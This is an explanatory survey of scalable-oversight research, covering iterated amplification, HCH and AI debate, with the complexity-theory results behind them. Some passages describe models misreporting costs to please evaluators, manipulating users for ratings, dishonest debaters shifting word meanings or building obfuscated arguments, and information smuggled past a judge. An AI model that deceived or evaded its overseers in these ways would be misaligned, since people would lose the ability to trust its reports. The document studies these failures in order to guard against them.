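# Amplification and Debate: Do Honest Arguments Win, and Do Teams of Aligned Agents Stay Aligned?

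## Amplification, debate and the two questions they leave open

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of a model, and the model then learns to reproduce the group's answers. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, decides which won.

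Both methods came out of OpenAI in 2018, and Paul Christiano, then a researcher there, worked on both. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out amplification, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out debate. Work on debate has since spread beyond OpenAI. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), from Google DeepMind, reworked its theory, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) studied it in practice.

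Both methods aim to produce an aligned system, meaning one that tries to do what the people it works for want, whether or not it is competent enough to succeed. A model that assesses a transit plan for a city is aligned if it tries to give its best estimate of the construction cost, even if it gets the cost wrong. It is competent but misaligned if it works out the true cost and reports a lower one because its evaluators reward cheap plans.

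### Why supervision fails when the supervisor cannot check the work

To train a model, developers need a way to score what it does. For a game of Go, a program can compute the score. For labelling photographs or steering a robot, a person can show the model what to do or judge its attempts. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with tasks that neither method covers, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They call these tasks "beyond human scale". No single person can do such a task, or take in enough of it to tell whether a model has done it well.

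Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to imitate human judgments of such designs, but those judgments may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn from the long-run results of transit systems, but each data point takes ten years. In practice, developers often fall back on a short-term proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. Training a model hard on a proxy tends to break the correlation between the proxy and what it was meant to measure. A model that maximises satisfaction ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

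Irving and colleagues describe the same problem as a series of increasingly difficult cases. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. Another model might point them out, but its criticisms may also have flaws, and a person may be no better at spotting those.

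In a 2018 interview with Robert Wiblin, Christiano observed that training an aligned AI looks easier if the overseer is smarter than the AI. Much alignment research tacitly assumes such an overseer, usually a human who can follow what the model is doing. Christiano split the problem into two parts. The first is to train an aligned AI given an overseer smarter than it is. The second is to produce that overseer, and to keep doing so as the models improve.

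Christiano gave the overseer two jobs. The first is to score the model's behaviour, because training pushes the model towards behaviour that scores well. The second is to make sure that the model behaves acceptably in situations that training did not cover, for instance by inventing cases in which the model might go wrong or by examining its internal workings. He thought researchers understood the second job less well than the first. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced debate, presents it as a way to get a training signal for complex goals and leaves the second job, robustness, to other techniques.

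### The amplification loop

Amplification builds the overseer from copies of the model itself. Christiano compared this to a team of twenty people overseeing one person who is slightly smarter than any of them. The gap is slight because the copies are only one small training step behind the model they oversee. If twenty copies can divide up the work of judging an action, together they may judge it better than the newer model could alone.

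Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model in training, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for H working with several copies of X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question from a pool of training questions, puts a sub-question to X and reads the answer. After a fixed number of sub-questions H gives a final answer, and the system stores the whole exchange.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would do, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining the answers.
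3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X as assistants, answers further questions without taking up H's time.
4. X learns to produce directly the answers that H′ and its assistants reached together.

Training X on the team's answers is called distillation. The process is "iterated" because each improved X becomes the assistant in the next round.

Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. H might ask X to compare how useful the designs are, compare their total cost and search for risks in each. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. Once X can, for example, estimate what a comparable project cost, H can use several such estimates to work out a likely construction cost for the new design. X then learns to estimate construction costs directly, so H can ask about the costs of construction,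 maintenance and disruption to the city, and add them up. At each stage the team is modestly better than X alone, and X learns to match it.

Each round of training splits a question only once. The long chain of splitting builds up across rounds, because X has learned from the answers its team produced in earlier rounds. The finished model doesn't have to split questions and may instead learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving the parts separately can be much less efficient.

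The loop also has no outside measure of success. Systems such as AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess, improve through a similar alternation between a slow, strong procedure and a fast model that imitates it, but the rules of the game determine who won. No comparable rule determines which transit design is better. The standard is implicit in how H weighs cost against coverage and how much risk H will accept, and the hope is that X learns these value judgments along with the skill. The result therefore depends heavily on how H combines answers and on the pool of training questions, which has to include sub-questions as well as the questions people care about. A model trained only on whole transit designs would be little help to H in estimating the cost of a tunnel.

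In 2018 it was unclear whether any of this would carry over to real tasks. The paper's experiments used toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H.

### HCH, the limit of the loop

It helps to ask what the loop would produce if every training step worked perfectly. Call the useless starting model X₀. With no help to be had, the first team is just H, so a perfect copy X₁ answers as H would alone. From then on

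Xₙ₊₁ = Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ).

X₂ answers as H would with assistants who are each as good as H. X₃ answers as H would if those assistants had such assistants of their own, and so on. If each person asks k sub-questions, Xₙ stands for a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people. With three sub-questions each, ten rounds give a tree of 29,524 people. Christiano and colleagues mean this tree when they write that a successful run approximates an "exponentially large team of copies of H".

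Christiano calls the idealised tree HCH, a deliberately self-referential name short for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is a person answering a question who can pass sub-questions to further copies of the same arrangement, or in symbols HCH = Amplifyᴴ(HCH). For the transit question, the person at the top might have an hour, and would ask one copy about usefulness and another about cost. The copy asked about cost would pass on questions about construction and maintenance, and somewhere far down a person would look up what one comparable project had cost, without anyone in the tree reading the whole design.

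HCH is a useful thought experiment because it contains no trained models, which lets us consider the arrangement of people and questions apart from everything that could go wrong in machine learning. If HCH would give bad advice about transit systems, a faithful imitation of it would too. Even if HCH would give good advice, a trained model might not imitate it faithfully.

### The rules of debate

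Irving and colleagues define the basic debate game in five rules:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

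The judge also needs an instruction, and the paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn by self-play, which means playing the game against each other repeatedly. Since people cannot judge millions of debates, another model can learn to predict the human verdict and judge most of them. The debate is needed only for training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the answer that a debater would have opened with.

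In the transit case, suppose Alice names the first design and Bob the second. Alice claims hers costs less over its lifetime. Bob replies that her figure leaves out the upkeep of a tunnel. Alice shows the judge the budget line that includes it. The judge could not have worked out the cost of either design but can read a budget line. The debate ends when a debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt just as sure before hearing about the tunnel.

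The paper adds two conditions that ordinary discussions lack. First, a debater who abandons one line of argument for another admits defeat. If Alice answered the point about the tunnel by proposing a third design, she should lose, because Bob's objection to the first design would still stand. Second, debaters may lie in their statements, but they must not be able to forge the evidence they reveal. A debate about a budget could not be settled if the judge could never see the budget.

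The rules don't require either debater to be honest. Each says whatever it expects will win, and Christiano stressed in 2018 that if garbage won, both would argue for garbage. The honest strategy, one of many available, is to defend the correct answer with claims that the debater believes are true. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which would favour the honest strategy. They regard this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

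### One tree, taken whole or along one path

The transit question depends on a large tree of considerations, with usefulness, cost and risk near the top and single facts at the bottom. Amplification works through the tree. In HCH, somebody answers every sub-question that anyone asks, and the answers flow back to the top. A debate follows one path down the tree. The debaters disagree about the design, then about its cost, then about one tunnel, and the judge rules only on the last point. If every question split into three and the tree were five levels deep, there would be 243 questions at the bottom, and a debate would reach one of them.

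A single path can count as evidence about the whole tree because an opponent chose it. Bob could have attacked any part of Alice's case, so if he still lost, that suggests the other parts would have held too. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching one game between two strong Go players, from which a novice can learn something about which opening moves were good. In slides for a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state the condition that the two debaters understand the full tree while the human verifies one path. If the debaters don't understand the tree, Bob may attack the wrong branch, and his loss is then not good evidence about the others.

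The methods also differ in who answers the sub-questions, which Christiano and colleagues call the largest conceptual difference. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each one, with no stake in the final verdict. In debate, the answers come from a debater trained to defend a particular conclusion. An assistant estimating tunnel upkeep in amplification has no reason to distort the estimate, but an honest mistake may pass up the tree without anyone looking for it. A debater has a strong incentive to distort the estimate, but it faces an opponent who gains by exposing the distortion.

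Even so, whether amplification and debate work depends on similar facts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) groups them with factored cognition, the research organisation Ought's name for splitting a difficult task into subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time. Christiano said in 2018 that he thought it very likely that amplification and debate either both work or both fail.

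### The two questions

Later in the 2018 interview, Christiano named the main conceptual uncertainty in each proposal. He asked whether telling the truth and saying useful things is a winning strategy in debate. For amplification, he asked whether anyone can assemble aligned agents into a large team that is smarter than its members and still aligned.

He thought neither question had an obvious answer. True and useful statements are a tiny part of everything a debater could say, so it would be surprising if they were also the most persuasive. A first guess would be that something else wins debates, such as the slickest soundbite. He was cautiously optimistic because of a kind of bootstrapping. A careful judge's snap verdicts tend to be right on easy questions, so a short debate that ends in an easy question can settle a harder one, and a long debate can end in a question that a short debate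 would settle. This process can't start unless the judge's snap verdicts have some connection with the truth.

A year later, in a conversation published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano divided the open work into three kinds. The first is conceptual work on which approaches could scale to very powerful systems. The second is experiments with people, to test whether they can judge between competing experts and whether they can break questions into at least slightly easier ones. The third is machine learning work on whether models can learn from objectives of this sort at all. Christiano had called the two questions conceptual in 2018, but in 2019 he described them mainly as facts about human reasoning that experiments could uncover. The questions are partly conceptual and partly empirical, because an argument on paper can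 show what a perfect judge would decide, but only a trial with people can show how far real judges fall short of that.

### What it would mean for honesty to win

"Honesty wins" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The weakest reading is that a winning honest strategy exists, meaning that for every question there is some way to defend the correct answer that the judge will accept whatever the opponent says. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy to complexity theory that assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. But a winning strategy can exist and still require too much computation to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the 2018 framework assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. If an honest defence of a transit design required simulating every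 journey in the city for a century, that defence would exist, but no debater could carry out the computation.

A stronger reading is that honesty by both debaters is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But if some lies do exactly as well with the judge as the truth does, a game can have both an honest equilibrium and a dishonest one, and nothing in the rules selects the honest one. Irving and colleagues hope for a still stronger result, that both debaters try to tell the truth in every equilibrium. They also hope that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to skip debate even if honesty won.

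Training might still fail to find the honest equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe how debaters could become honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the next debater that tries one. Self-play has worked well for Go, but OpenAI acknowledged that there is no guarantee it will reach optimal play in debate. Human debaters also fall short of optimal play. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that its debaters were strong but still made mistakes, such as misreading the story they were debating. A trial with imperfect debaters can therefore go badly even if the honest strategy would win under perfect play, or go well because the dishonest debaters argued poorly.

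The last reading concerns real judges. OpenAI suggested that people might fail as judges because they are not smart enough to decide even the simplest disputed fact, or because they believe whatever they want. In 2018 Christiano was more concerned about systematic errors than random ones. Random errors average out, so a judge who makes them 40 per cent of the time still gives a usable training signal, but a judge who is always too impressed by new stations teaches the debaters to talk about stations. He suspected that there may be a threshold of judging ability above which longer debates lead to more accurate verdicts, and did not know whether people are above it. His test case was a clever, well-trained judge who knows no calculus and has to decide between two quantum physicists.

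### What it would mean for a team to be more capable and still aligned

Amplification works only if a team of aligned agents is more capable than its members and is still aligned, and a team could meet either condition without the other. A team that is aligned but no more capable than its members wastes computing power, and one that is more capable but no longer aligned is what amplification is meant to prevent.

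For capability, Christiano and colleagues require only that the sub-answers help at all in each round. If ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from the team. They argue that this should be easier than organising people, because the team can be inefficient and its members can work one after another. There are also no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage, because each copy is trained solely to solve the problem it is given. This last point depends on the other half of the question, whether the copies really are trying to solve the problem. Even if each round brings a small gain, it is unclear how far the gains can go. Repeated rounds might take a team from pricing a station to designing a city's transport, or progress might level off at questions that nobody can answer without holding the whole problem in mind.

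Alignment requires that a group whose members all try to help is itself trying to help. It is less clear what trying to help means for a group than for a person. In the transit tree, one copy looks for savings, another forecasts demand, and the person at the top sees a few summaries. All of them may act in good faith and still produce a recommendation that favours something the city never asked for and nobody in the tree intended.

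Each round also has to preserve alignment. If Xₙ is aligned, the team built from it must be aligned, and so must the model Xₙ₊₁ that learns from the team. Xₙ₊₁ can be misaligned even when the team is aligned, because distillation teaches it to match the team's answers on the training questions, and it could match them all there and pursue some other aim elsewhere. HCH has no distillation step, so a proof that HCH is aligned would not show that distillation preserves alignment.

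## Proofs that honesty wins when debaters can compute anything

Irving and colleagues supported their hopes for debate with a theorem about an idealised version in which the judge is a computer program and the debaters can compute anything. In that version, the debater with the correct answer can always win, and the judge can settle far harder questions than it could alone.

### P, NP and PSPACE

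Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length n of the question. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For a question of 100 symbols, n³ is a million steps, which a computer finishes in a moment, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which is too many for any computer to finish in practice.

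The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. For example, scheduling a thousand exams without clashes may be very hard, but checking a finished timetable is easy. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, since a program can try every line of play while storing only the current one. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that each class is larger than the one inside it, but nobody has proved this.

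Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H. If H answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in P. If a single model offers an answer with evidence and H checks the evidence, the pair can solve the problems in NP. Debate extends this to PSPACE, where every problem has a polynomial-time judge and a debate with polynomially many moves in which optimal play gives the correct answer.

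### Why the correct side always has a reply

Take a pile of four counters. Two players take turns to remove one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Can the player who moves first force a win? Alice answers yes and Bob answers no, and they debate it by playing, with Alice moving first. Alice's claim amounts to this formula, in which every number is 1 or 2:

∃x ∀y ∃z: x + y + z = 4.

In words, Alice has a first move x such that, for every reply y by Bob, she has a move z that takes the last counter. Alice removes one counter. If Bob then removes one, she removes two, and if he removes two, she removes one. The judge only has to add three numbers.

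With three counters in the pile, the correct answer is no, and now Bob has a winning reply to either move. If Alice removes one, he removes two, and if she removes two, he removes one. In every such game, if none of Alice's moves works against all replies, then each of them has a reply that defeats it. The same reasoning applies at each later turn, so a debater who starts with the correct answer can keep a winning position until the judge rules. The judge doesn't need to know any theory of the game, such as the rule that the first player loses only when the pile is a multiple of three.

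Each move adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. An older theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a chain of these quantifiers, as long as the chain can grow with the length of the question. The proof also allows a different H for each problem, whereas a human judge stays the same.

Questions that look nothing like games can work the same way. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to split her total, and says there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob challenges the first figure. She says three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and he challenges the second. She says one from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10, and he challenges the second again. Alice now has to name 9 or 10 as a prime, and the judge can see that neither is. If she had said eight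 at the start, Bob would have found no false figure to challenge. Each challenge halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ needs about 100 challenges and one test of a single number.

Another older result shows that one untrusted model can prove the answer to any PSPACE problem to a polynomial-time judge, which raises the question of why debate needs two. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that earlier single-model methods fail when the computation has to consult something like human judgment or the web. Debate still works in that case because the debaters can argue over what the judge would say without having to rewrite the judge as an equation. The paper looks for single-model methods that also work there.

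### Cross-examination

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes how dishonest debaters escaped challenges by shifting the meaning of their words. In the debate about primes, Alice might argue that there are five primes up to 10 because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. Alice can wait to see whether Bob attacks the count or the addition, then choose the meaning that answers his objection.

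Bob could clear up this case with one question. But in the team's debates about physics problems, a phrase such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many reasonable meanings. For example, it could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air bubble inside it. The debaters had no space to explain every such phrase to the judge.

Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made her claim. The copy doesn't know what Bob later attacked, so it can't choose a meaning that avoids his attack. Bob may ask his question several times, perhaps ten, and quote whichever answer he likes to the judge. If the copies agree on a definition, he attacks the step it makes false. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. If Alice answers evasively, she can't easily rest her argument on the point she refused to confirm. The judge spends no time on any of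 this until Bob quotes an answer. Saving a copy is easy with a model, but human debaters can't be copied, so the team wrote rules that approximated copying and relied partly on good faith.

Cross-examination also raises the theoretical limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because a program could search through all possible transcripts while holding only one in memory. NEXP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long.

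Suppose a map has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and a short rule determines which ones touch. Alice claims that three colours are enough to give touching regions different colours. A full colouring would be too long to write down, but Bob can ask separate copies of Alice for the colours of any two touching regions. If a valid colouring exists, the copies can answer from it and Bob will find no error. If none exists, any fixed colouring gives some touching pair the same colour, and Bob asks about that pair. If the copies aren't working from a fixed colouring, he asks about the same region repeatedly until two answers differ. Alice has in effect committed herself to a full colouring, but the judge reads only a few of its entries.

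This relies on Bob knowing how Alice's copies would answer, which Barnes and colleagues arrange by making both debaters copies of the same model. But they think the resulting game has no equilibrium, because Alice wants to give answers Bob can't predict, while her copies have to agree with one another without conferring. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates have no secret way to coordinate but lose unless they choose the same move. Without an equilibrium, training has no stable honest outcome to settle on, whatever the theorem implies about optimal play. Newer protocols have dropped the idea for now, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem.

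### The same analysis for amplification

PSPACE has two equivalent definitions. Irving and colleagues match debate to the one based on games of polynomial length, and amplification to the one based on trees of sub-questions of polynomial depth. Debate can be shallower than amplification. To find the best of 1,000 transit designs, Alice names a design and Bob names a better one if any exists. This takes only two moves, provided the judge can compare two designs. An amplification tree that compares designs in pairs needs ten levels.

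*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extends the analysis to HCH and several other proposals. It assumes that the human can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, and that training produces an optimal model. A proposal reaches a complexity class if the human has some strategy that makes the optimal model's answers correct for every problem in the class. The human does not need to be able to verify those answers.

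In Hubinger's proof that HCH reaches PSPACE, each person receives a snapshot of a computation, carries out one step, passes the new snapshot to the next copy and returns the answer that comes back. The snapshot is short enough to pass on because problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory. Hubinger soon marked this result as out of date, because HCH can do better if people don't pass on the whole memory. A person can instead ask what one memory cell held at one step, which depends only on a few cells at the step before. HCH then reaches EXP, the problems that a program can solve in exponential time. If people can also pass on pointers, which refer to texts of any length and let them read only the part they need, HCH reaches every problem that a program can solve at all.

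| Class | Problems it contains | Idealised method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time | The judge alone |
| NP | A program can check a solution in polynomial time | One model offering evidence |
| PSPACE | A program can solve them with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | A program can solve them in exponential time | HCH with ordinary text |
| NEXP | A program can check a solution in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
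| R | A program can solve them in some finite time | HCH with pointers |

The higher rows don't make amplification the stronger method in practice. If each person carries out one step, a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs a tree 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, and amplification adds one level per round of training. The proofs also provide little evidence about alignment, because everyone in the tree follows a fixed mechanical procedure without error. They show that a team can be far more capable than its members, but they don't cover judgments that well-meaning people might get wrong together.

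### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have a very long transcript to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge has to read to decide correctly.

Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer, where each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. The total is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the circuit adds only one. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, or 2²⁰, the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long.

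The same method works on the judge's procedure. Alice writes out each step the original judge would have taken, Bob points to a mistake, and the new judge checks only that step. Any debate with a polynomial-size judge therefore shrinks to one in which the judge reads O(log n) bits, or at most a constant multiple of log n. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can ever look at only polynomially many places, so the debaters can cut the rest of the transcript. The problems a judge can settle with O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those that debate can decide efficiently. This class is called PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the question.

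If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, which is about 20 for a question of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs "only around 20 queries" for such a question regardless of the problem's complexity, but 20 is the minimum. If the original judge's procedure needed n², or a trillion, gates, their formula would guarantee that 43 queries are enough. That is still very little reading, but the count excludes the work of understanding what the bits mean and assumes that Bob knows which of Alice's trillion values is wrong. The paper leaves open whether the result would survive limits on the debaters' computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave at all like this.

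### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume a judge who makes no errors and debaters who play optimally with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

One reader of Hubinger's post argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so no machine can play these games optimally, and arguments about optimal play can't show that a real system is safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen under optimal play, just as a learning algorithm deserves more trust if it provably works with unlimited data. The second reader added that complexity classes describe people badly, since a person can solve small cases of very hard problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Both readers have a point. The proofs rule out one way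 for debate to fail, in which a liar beats a perfect judge, but they give no estimate of how real debaters will do.

The 2018 paper itself raises several doubts. One concerns a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow their dispute to a single inference, but the judge may not know what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and left open whether people could check such steps. They also doubted that a single line of argument can replace a judgment that weighs many considerations. If the considerations simply add up, as costs do, Bob can challenge the one false figure. It is less clear what he should challenge if Alice has wrongly weighed a station's beauty against its price.

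*How to Avoid Debate* adds that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Self-play ensures equal ability, because the same model can argue both sides, but truthfulness is harder to ensure. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, since what the judge does when both lie doesn't affect optimal play. But it may affect training, because if the judge rewards complete honesty but not a reduction in lying, models that start out dishonest have no gradual way to reach the honest strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead, though they admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

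Randomness is a further problem, because halving a long computation exposes a lie only if each step has one correct result. Suppose the debaters simulate 100 days of bus travel, with an even chance of rain each day. Alice could make every day dry. Bob can't fault any single day, even though the chance of 100 dry days is about 1 in 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem.

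Bob knows which half of Alice's claim is false at every split because he is assumed to have unlimited computing power. A debater with limited power may be sure that an argument contains an error and still be unable to find it, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

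## Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often deliberately produce an obfuscated argument, so that neither side can locate the error. They had seen such arguments in debates between people about physics problems and had no fix.

### An error that nobody can find

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can be sure that RSA-2048 has factors, but no known method could find them in a reasonable time.

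Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so nobody needs to search beyond that. Alice picks a number X within this range and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has none from X upwards.

Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. If Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range. He doesn't have the computing power to do that, so he can only guess. Reaching a single number takes about 1,000 halvings, and his chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. In the earlier debate about the primes up to 20, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half.

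Bob argues that RSA-2048 is not prime because it fails a primality test. He says the test is reliable because a certain lemma is true and implies that a prime never fails the test. But Alice can give him the same answer he gave her, that one of the steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular example to defeat debate. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so Alice's failure to find a mistake would be stronger evidence than her failure to find the factors. The judge could also check every step of a short proof. The problem arises when the honest argument is also long.

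Suppose an honest argument and an obfuscated one each have 1,000 steps, and each conclusion depends on every step. The obfuscated argument has one false step. If the judge checks 20 random steps of each, the honest argument always passes, and the obfuscated one passes 98 per cent of the time. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound and the other says it has a flaw somewhere. To tell the arguments apart with any confidence, the judge would have to check most of the steps, which debate was meant to avoid.

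Alice can construct an argument like this for a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true, then claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Alice can split each of these claims in a similar way with new statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

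Holding a second debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated may not help, because Bob may be unable to justify his suspicion to the judge step by step. He may have good reason for it, but the reason may be something like a physicist's sense, learned from many past problems, that a certain way of setting up a problem tends to get messy.

Amplification has the same problem. Barnes explained that a person in the tree may split a question into sub-questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree can give a wrong answer and still look sound unless somebody expands all of it.

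### The limit at MA

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust them only on conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally make mistakes. A correct claim has a polynomial-length proof that the checker accepts with probability above 2/3, while any supposed proof of an incorrect claim is accepted with probability below 1/3.

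In practice, this means that a debater must be able to write out the whole argument, and a checker, which could be a model trained to imitate a person, must be able to go through it. Barnes and Christiano point out that if both are feasible, there is little need for an elaborate debate. Consistent with this, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that any debate in which the honest opponent is efficient can be replaced by an argument by a single model, with the same guarantees.

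MA is believed to be far smaller than PSPACE, let alone NEXP. Barnes and Christiano thought that a debate limited to MA would be unable to verify many important decisions. An expert is often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The expert's reasoning is short because it relies on concepts that the expert may trust from long experience.

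They did note that random checks are enough for some arguments. A few checks will probably find a flaw in a short argument if there is one. A robust argument's conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong, so if the conclusion is wrong, a few checks will probably find a bad step.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate for when Alice can write out the whole argument. They call it doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only modest computing power. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict the oracle's answers, so only the judge's questions take up people's time.

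In the basic protocol, as in the circuit debate, Alice writes out every step of her work, and a person judges only the step that Bob disputes. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the person answers a fixed number of questions however large T is. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Alice can't hide an error from Bob, because every step is written out and small enough for him to check.

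The main theorem allows for human judgments that vary. Suppose the task is to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to exclude any study with a clear flaw. Reasonable people will disagree about some studies, so Alice states the probability that a person would call a given study flawed, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and Bob wins otherwise.

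The protocol also prevents Alice from choosing convenient outcomes, as she did when she made all 100 simulated days dry. For each day, she states the chance of rain, here 1/2. A separate copy of each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. It rains if the result is no more than 1/2. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so it rains. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is truly random, so Alice can't control it alone.

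Alice could still make many errors that are each too small to notice. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, and the plan fails if any step fails. It succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. If Alice says that no step can fail, each of her figures is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but together they imply that the plan is certain to succeed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which means that shifting the probability of every human judgment by at most ε shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kε. In the plan above, K is about as large as the number of steps, T. The number of human judgments that the judge needs grows with K², so debate saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a procedure of a million steps.

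Under this condition, if Alice's claim is correct, she can win with probability at least 3/5 whatever Bob does (completeness). If her claim is incorrect, Bob can hold her to a probability of at most 2/5 whatever she does (soundness). Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The proof assistant Lean has verified a version of the proof. But the constants are so large that even with K = 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million human judgments on the disputed step. Nobody could run it as written, but the theorem is useful for showing how the required work grows.

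Because the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities, she has some freedom over what to report. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that she can use this freedom to give the judge information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though each report is accurate enough to pass and the verdict is correct.

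### When the full argument is too long to write

A 2024 follow-up, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains the main limitation of doubly-efficient debate. A model may have learned shortcuts that let it answer a question quickly, in steps that no person could judge. A version of the reasoning that people could judge might be as long as all the text the model was trained on. In that case Alice knows the answer but can't write out the argument that the protocol requires.

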